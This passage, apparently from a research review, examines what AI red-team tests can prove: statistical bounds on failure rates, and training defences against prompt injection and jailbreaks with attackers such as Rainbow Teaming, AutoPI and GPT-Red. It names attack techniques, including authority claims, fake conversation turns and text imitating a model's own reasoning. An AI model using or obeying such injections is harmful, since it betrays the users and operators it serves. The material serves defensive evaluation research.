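The two sets of chatbot logs used in *WildTeaming at Scale* offer a rough example. One contained 2,526 clusters of tactics, the other contained 3,903, and about 741 appeared in both. The formula therefore gives a total of about 13,300 clusters, more than twice the 5,688 that the researchers found. This estimate would be too low if users copied popular jailbreaks from each other, and it could be too high if tactics were grouped inconsistently.

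### What a test without failures can rule out

If a test finds no failures, developers can still calculate how high the failure rate could be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains what such results can establish. It is a preprint by one researcher at a company, APIsec Research Labs, but most of its argument consists of elementary formulas that readers can check.

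If a target fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this happening is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, this gives an upper bound of 0.57% with 95% confidence, or about one failure in 174 prompts. For 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%.

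Testing a target on 520 prompts is useful for finding common failures but not rare ones. A target that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, or 299,572 if the target fails on one prompt in 100,000.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. If an unsafe target fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, the unsafe target is 0.77 times as likely as the safe one to pass all 520 prompts. Someone who thought the target was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test should now put the chance that it is unsafe at 44%.

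If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result is strong evidence, with a factor of about 0.07. Kaur concludes that it is then stronger evidence than a single failure would be. But at these rates, a single failure in 520 prompts is also evidence for the safer target, because the unsafe one would be expected to fail about five times. The failure still proves that the target can produce the harmful output.

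### Prompts that fail together

These bounds assume independent prompts, whereas testers often write many variations of a few templates. If a target refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new prompt would. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between the results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by this figure gives an effective sample size. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 520 prompts are worth about 274. The upper bound then rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. With groups of 25, it rises to about 1.9%. If all 520 prompts always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one.

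Kaur describes the effective sample size as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Either way, developers need a value for ρ, and they cannot estimate it from a test without failures, because every prompt had the same result. They would have to use results from another target that sometimes fails, or assume a cautious value.

Sampling several replies to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which described worse-than-reference replies to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in total, but the report did not give the number of bad replies. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that drew a bad reply but not the share of replies that were bad, which is the rate users would experience.

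### Why a campaign counts as one trial

Kaur treats a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it includes thousands of prompts, because the prompts depend on each other. A second trial must use a different random seed or operator and carry nothing over from the first.

The bound depends heavily on whether each query or each campaign counts as an independent trial. MAP-Elites found no failures in GPT-5-Mini with a budget of 15,000 queries. Treating the queries in a search like this as independent would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the failure rate. If the whole search counts as one trial, it shows with 95% confidence only that another such campaign would find a failure less than 95% of the time. Twenty campaigns with no failures found would lower that limit to 14%, and 59 would lower it to 5%.

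The 0.02% would be a failure rate per prompt, whereas the 14% is the chance that an entire adaptive search finds a failure. The 14% is often closer to what developers want to know about a determined attacker, who needs to succeed only once.

A single campaign can also be strong evidence if it would probably have exposed an unsafe target. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe target and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. "Safe" here means that the risk is acceptable, so q₀ may be above zero. If n independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the target is unsafe change by a factor of

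[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the probability of a clean campaign is 0.1 if the target is unsafe and 0.9 if it is safe, so a clean campaign reduces the odds that the target is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds, so the campaign provides log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If q₀ is 0.85, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.15, the odds fall only to two thirds, and five clean campaigns together provide 2.92 bits.

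| Chance of success against an unsafe target | Against a safe target | Clean campaigns | Evidence in bits | Chance that the target is unsafe, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 5 | 15.85 | 0.002% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 | 12% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | any number | 0 | 50% |

The rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real attackers. (A caption in the preprint gives a hundredfold difference in evidence between the two kinds of campaign, but by its own figures the difference per campaign is about fivefold.) Both attackers succeed against 90% of unsafe targets, so they would look equally useful if only that rate were reported. When an attack breaks safe and unsafe targets at similar rates, neither its failures nor its successes reveal much about whether a target is safe. With rates of 0.9 for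 unsafe targets and 0.85 for safe ones, a successful campaign provides only 0.08 bits of evidence that the target is unsafe.

### Measuring the two rates

To measure q₁, developers need a positive control, a model they know to be unsafe in the relevant way. They run the same campaign on this model several times and record how often the campaign succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rates.

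Ten campaigns would give only a rough estimate of q₁. If nine of them succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, with q₀ still at 0.1, a clean campaign against the real target would provide about 1 bit instead of 3.17. The control must also resemble the target. A campaign that breaks an older model nine times in ten may never break a newer one with the same dangerous ability and better defences. If the target detects the test and behaves more cautiously than usual, the campaign would also look more reliable than it is.

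The rate for safe targets is even harder to measure, because developers must first establish that some model is acceptably safe, which is the judgement the test is meant to support. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀ when no direct estimate is available, which gives a cautious figure for the strength of the evidence.

The comparison between the control and the target also has to be like for like. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires the rates to estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. In their example, a medical trial compares two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with an old one, which would be unfair even if the trial were very large. Measurement validity requires the prompts, judge and procedure to measure those quantities accurately.

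They propose stating the intended quantity as a probabilistic threat model, which specifies the success criteria, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The control's success rate does not apply to the target's test if the attacker has 100 turns against the control and ten against the target, or if the judge recognises failures in one model's writing style but misses them in the other's. Larger samples reduce random error but do not fix either problem.

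### From test prompts to real use

All of these estimates, such as a bound of 0.57%, apply only to further prompts from the same source as the test prompts. A missing mass of 3%, for example, is the chance that the same attacker's next prompt causes a new kind of failure. The deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that the target receives in real use, may be quite different.

For example, suppose a target always fails on a particular type of request that makes up one in a million test prompts and 30% of real inputs. It will almost certainly pass a test of 520 prompts, yet fail on at least 30% of real inputs. Finding this failure reliably would take millions of test prompts. If the test source never produces that type of request, no number of prompts will reveal the failure.

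Developers therefore need an assumption that links the test and deployment distributions. They can assume, for example, that no type of input is more than c times as common in deployment as in testing. The failure rate in deployment is then at most c times the rate in testing. If c is 10, an upper bound of 0.57% on the test failure rate becomes 5.7% in deployment. If c is 200, the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. If real users send anything that the test source cannot produce, no finite c is large enough.

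Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries from the LMSYS-Chat-1M logs. Requests within the test sets had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and about 0.06 to the user queries. This confirms that the sets do not represent ordinary use, though their designers never meant them to. It does not show how closely they resemble real attacks. Kaur notes that no large public collection of real attack traffic seems to exist, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the current test sets.

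Such a collection of past attacks would help, but it is an imperfect sample of future attacks because attackers change their methods when defences improve. The prompts from a diverse automated search may include methods that real attackers have not yet tried, which helps find failures. But the frequencies of these prompts depend on the search's rewards and its choice of cells, and there is no reason to expect them to match those in deployment.

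### Forecasting from near misses

A test that finds no failures is more informative if developers also record how close each prompt came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict failures too rare for a small test to reveal. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows a specified behaviour. A query that draws a refusal 999 times in 1,000 and the behaviour once has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but a single try would usually look safe.

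Small probabilities add up. If a million users each send a query with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. For a mixture of queries with probabilities p₁ to p_n, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

Much of the risk often comes from the few most dangerous queries, so the researchers forecast how dangerous the worst query will be in a larger sample. They convert each query's probability p of producing a failure into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ often falls linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the larger sample.

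Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, so the worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

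Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

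Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any replies. The probability of useful harmful instructions would also include all the other ways to word them. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked them for a keyword. This method is closer to real use but takes much more computation. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

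The method can also help red-teamers choose an attacker. The researchers compared two attackers, one costing 10 to 100 times as much per query as the other, and used small samples to predict which would find the more dangerous query on the same budget. The prediction was correct in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always picking the attacker that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the prediction was correct 79% of the time.

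These forecasts are more informative than a zero-failure bound because they use differences between queries that all appeared to pass. However, they need a behaviour to measure, so they cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has specified. They also assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the tests did not include adaptive attackers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. An adaptive search can find such attacks, but Jones and colleagues point out that it may also find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones because it searches in the wrong place.

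## Whether diverse search protects against attacks it did not find

A more direct way to check whether a search missed much is to train the target on the attacks the search found, then test it on attacks held out of training. If the target resists those too, the training attacks were varied enough to prepare it for them, and the test doesn't require counting the kinds of failure that exist. The result is stronger evidence if the held-out attacks come from a new search against the trained target, which is a much harder test than attacks left over from the original search.

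### Two results for one fine-tuned model

In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues ran both tests on Llama 2-chat 7B. They used Rainbow Teaming to build 15 archives of attacks against it, totaling 1,500 prompts, and set three archives aside. They used Llama 2-chat 70B to write safe refusals to the prompts in the other 12, then fine-tuned the 7B model on these examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share of the 300 held-out prompts that drew an unsafe answer fell from 92% before the training to 0.3%, or about one prompt, afterwards. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

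The researchers then ran Rainbow Teaming again from the start, this time against the fine-tuned model. After 2,000 rounds, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

The two figures measure different things. The held-out archives came from the same attacker as the training archives and used the same 100 cells and the same target, the original model. The 0.3% success rate therefore shows that the model would have learned almost nothing new from another archive from this source. The new search could adapt to the fine-tuned model. Its 39% is the share of cells in which the best of many attempts worked, so it would be higher than the rate for fixed prompts even without any new kind of attack.

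Cell coverage did not predict this result. The training set held 12 prompts for every cell of the grid, most of them successful attacks, yet the same attacker could still find a working attack for 39 of those cells. The 12 archives had covered every cell but did not exhaust the failures within them. It is unclear how many of the 39 attacks were of a new kind. Some may be variants of old attacks that the training did not stop, and the training may also have created new weaknesses. The researchers expected further rounds of search and training to lower the rate, but they did not test this.

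After fine-tuning, PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench also fell from 14% to zero, even though the training had used none of PAIR's prompts. This is some evidence of protection against a different attack, but PAIR had succeeded so rarely against the original model that the test could not have revealed much.

### Attacks written for another model

The fine-tuned model was in effect a new target, and the held-out prompts had been written for the old one. The full results of Samvelyan and colleagues' transfer tests show that such prompts may reveal little about a new target's weaknesses. The table gives the share of each model's archive prompts that worked on each target, counting a prompt as successful if any of four replies was unsafe.

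| Prompts developed against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, prompts succeeded about half as often on a new target as on the original one, but success rates on new targets ranged from 1% to 93%. Attacks developed against the more robust models usually transferred better.

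The Llama 2-chat 7B column shows that even when attacks written for another model rarely succeed, a fresh search can give almost any result. For the fine-tuned model, the fresh search gave 39%. A developer could not have predicted from the 0.3% alone whether it would give 5% or 95%.

### Whether broader training gives broader protection

Diverse search is worthwhile for defence if training on varied attacks protects a target better than training on the same number of similar ones. Recent studies of this question are mostly about indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. The agent should ignore those instructions and still finish the user's task, so refusing everything suspicious does not solve the problem.

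In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier defences fail because they learned from a handful of handwritten attack templates. They tested several defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated messaging, banking, travel and office work. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Some of this gap may come from how the cases were selected, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that the researchers had chosen as vulnerable.

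A trained attacker does not necessarily provide more variety than templates do. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) also reports that the trained attacker's prompts clustered around two templates, and that adding them to the target's training data raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. If both rates refer to the 420 fixed-attack cases, the difference is 21 cases, so chance could explain part of it.

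The same group found a larger difference in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The group trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each attacker's attacks, then tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on.

| Source of the training attacks | Attacker's success rate during its own training | Success rate of the strongest unseen attack afterwards |
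|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% |

PISmith was about twice as successful as RL-Hammer, but its attacks left the target more vulnerable. The sample may again be small, since the two rates in the last column match 19 and 11 successes in 40 cases, and the group's earlier study used 40 cases for its adaptive attacks.

This comparison shows that an attacker's success rate poorly predicts how useful its attacks are for training. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of variety, because both attackers ended up using only a few strategies and He and colleagues attribute the gap only partly to this. A better test would vary the number of strategies in the training data while keeping the amount of data fixed. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of jailbreaks, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), which did this and found that wider coverage of attack skills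 improved robustness to unseen attacks.

A defence called SecAlign is an apparent counterexample. Its developers trained it on two simple types of attack and reported that it resisted stronger, unseen ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign. The early result may have held only for the attacks available at the time.

To get more varied training data, both studies by He and colleagues reward the attacker for new strategies. They use dictionary learning, a method that approximates the numerical representation x of an attack as

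x ≈ Dz,

where the columns of D are reusable components and z has only a few nonzero entries, so each attack combines a few components. A paraphrase of an old attack should be easy to rebuild from existing components and earn little. A successful attack that earlier components explain badly earns more. The aim is to pay for a new way of overriding the user's task and not for new wording.

Attacks rarely succeeded against the resulting defences. In the earlier study by He and colleagues, six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time on average against each of two models, and none reached 10%. In the later study, success rates on AgentDojo ranged from 0% to 10% across three models. One attack in the later study was itself an archive search based on MAP-Elites, with up to hundreds of tries per task. But both studies also changed how the target learns. The earlier one trains the agent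 to check each action against the user's request, and the later one rewards or penalises individual tokens. The low success rates are therefore evidence for each method as a whole, and how much attack variety contributed is uncertain.

### AutoPI and coverage of techniques

Each of these studies defines variety differently, so their attackers are hard to compare. Damianakis and Psounis propose a shared list, PIAtlas, which sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. The version they use has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their measure, technique coverage, is the share of entries with at least one successful attack, similar to the strict cell coverage of an archive.

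Their attacker, AutoPI, works through the list for every scenario, where a scenario combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. It first tries a fixed attack from the benchmark. A language model then writes one attack for each sub-technique and rewrites each failed attack up to three times, using a judge's explanation of why it failed. The search stops at the first success, so each scenario gets at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts. A second version skips the list and only refines the fixed attack.

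The researchers compared AutoPI with other recent attackers on 949 AgentDojo scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Each attacker had the same amount of computation for the success rates below, but the technique counts come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Scenarios with a success | Techniques with a success, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining the fixed attack | 68.2% | 20 |
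| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 31 |

The attacker with the most techniques broke the fewest scenarios. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many, but over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer who looked only at success rates would choose Climbing the Hill and might get much less varied training data. The full version of AutoPI also has gaps, since three techniques that worked for at least one of its competitors never worked for it.

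The comparison somewhat favours AutoPI, because it writes attacks from the same list that is later used to grade them. To reduce this problem, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label all the successful attacks without telling it which attacker had written them. They also compared samples of 98 successes from each attacker. In these samples, AutoPI still used the most techniques, with an average of 22.9, but PIMiner was close behind with 20.4. When they measured variety with embeddings instead, PIMiner matched AutoPI with one embedding model and beat it with another. AutoPI led on both measures when they excluded scenarios that the fixed attack had already broken.

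The results on a stronger target, Claude Haiku 5.5, are much less certain. AutoPI broke six of 97 scenarios, compared with five each for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill. The paper's claim of up to 50% higher success and 400% higher class coverage on this target is based on these few successes.

Damianakis and Psounis did not train a target on AutoPI's attacks. Their results show that working through a list finds more of the listed techniques. This may provide better training data, but they leave that question to future work.

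### GPT-Red: variety from many opponents

GPT-Red, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6, relies on a varied set of opponents to keep its attacks diverse. It learns by self-play, which means that the attacker and the targets improve by competing with each other. In each round, the program:

1. picks a task, a target, and a place where the attacker may write, such as one search result or one file
2. gives the attacker a goal, such as making the target leak private data
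3. lets the attacker try drafts on the target and study the replies before it submits a final attack
4. rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach
5. rewards the attacker if the attack succeeds, and the target if it resists and finishes the original task.

Reinforcement learning then updates both. The attacker began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models.

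OpenAI lists diversity as one of three goals for its attacker, GPT-Red, alongside generalisation to new situations and valid attacks. GPT-Red should be able to produce different types of attack even when the aim is the same. Early runs with a single target often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many targets that were robust to different attacks, so that no one strategy would beat them all.

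The evidence that this worked is limited. In one test, the researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the attacker had learned different strategies for different targets. But an attack can also fail to transfer because the second target is more robust or reacts differently to small changes in wording. The prompts written for Mistral 7B, for example, failed on Llama 2 even though they were not a different kind of attack. For the final model, the company bases its claim of strong diversity on "qualitative inspection". The paper gives no diversity score and no count of the techniques GPT-Red used.

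GPT-Red's large lead over human red-teamers also does not show whether diverse search protects against attacks it did not find. The comparison used scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had a single attempt at each attack, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. Repeated testing therefore probably explains part of GPT-Red's advantage. OpenAI warns that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would not generate.

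### How GPT-5.6 handled held-out attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of held-out attack, some much further from its training than others.

| Held-out test | Result |
|---|---|
| The more successful half of a set of GPT-Red attacks, after training on the other half | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, across this test and the next two |
| One dataset from each broad area, such as web search | as above |
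| All agentic coding tasks | as above |
| A new GPT-Red search on the competition's scenarios | fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| The competition's attacks by human red-teamers | none succeeded |

These are stronger tests than the three held-out archives in the Rainbow Teaming experiment. GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks on coding tasks even though its training on GPT-Red's attacks had excluded such tasks. The new GPT-Red search, the closest equivalent to the repeated Rainbow Teaming search that reached 39%, had a far lower success rate.

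However, GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and most of these tests. If it never uses a technique, the target will not have learned to resist it, and those tests will not reveal the gap. The human attacks come from another source, but people wrote them in 2025 and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

Another of the company's results shows how much one missing technique can matter. GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats an attacker's instructions as its own plan. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks despite substantial robustness training, while GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. The technique tended to appear late in the attacker's training, after simpler ones, so a shorter run might have missed it. Outside researchers discovered it independently around the same time, so attackers could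 have found it too.

OpenAI says GPT-Red has trained less on images, multi-turn attacks and attempts to obtain forbidden content. Most of the published robustness results concern prompt injection and give little evidence about these other areas.

### What developers claim

OpenAI's claims for GPT-5.6 are success rates on particular tests. The company says robustness "remains far from solved" and does not estimate what share of possible attacks or failure modes GPT-Red has found.

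Other developers seem to take a similar approach. Damianakis and Psounis quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports on the model's safety tests and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes an attacker that earns rewards for new techniques, not new wording. But Damianakis and Psounis note that Google publishes neither its list of strategies nor any coverage figures.

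A result from Google's report also shows why a strong adaptive attacker may not be enough. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only fake conversation turns, the model withstood it in 36%. The general attacker could also use that technique, so a thorough search would have succeeded at least as often as the restricted one. The general attacker had therefore missed many attacks that used a known technique.

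Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best possible attacker that uses only techniques from class c. If C is the set of all classes and S contains only the classes that a test includes, then

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C.

The test overstates the target's worst-case robustness unless S includes the attack class to which the target is most vulnerable. Adding more attacks from the classes already in S does not correct this. The inequality also assumes the best attacker for each class, and the Gemini result suggests that real attackers can be much weaker.

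### Whether steady improvement is enough

A developer could reply that defence does not require a claim about coverage. If each version resists new attacks better than the last, users are safer, however many weaknesses remain. GPT-Red's success rate on the competition's scenarios fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

This is a good argument for using diverse attacks in training, and held-out tests are the right way to check whether the training worked. The argument is weaker if the same attacker generates both the training data and the tests. The attack success rate may then fall because the target has become robust in general, or because it has learned the patterns in that attacker's attacks. Testing with an attacker built differently can help distinguish these explanations, as the unseen attacks did for the targets trained on PISmith and RL-Hammer.

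An improvement on one kind of attack can also hide a decline on another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted in. Testing only tool results would have shown the improvement and missed the decline. Developers therefore need to test a range of attacks even if their only aim is to improve the model. A list of attack techniques and places where attacks can appear helps them notice what they have left out.

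A rate that has stopped falling is ambiguous as well, because the target may have few weaknesses left or the attacker may have run out of ideas. One test would be to leave a whole technique out of the target's training and then run a new search that uses only that technique. If the target resisted it about as well as the techniques it had trained on, its protection would probably extend to some attacks that nobody has listed. OpenAI did something similar with task areas, holding out agentic coding. He et al. tested attack methods that were absent from training, but a new method can still produce attacks that use a familiar technique.
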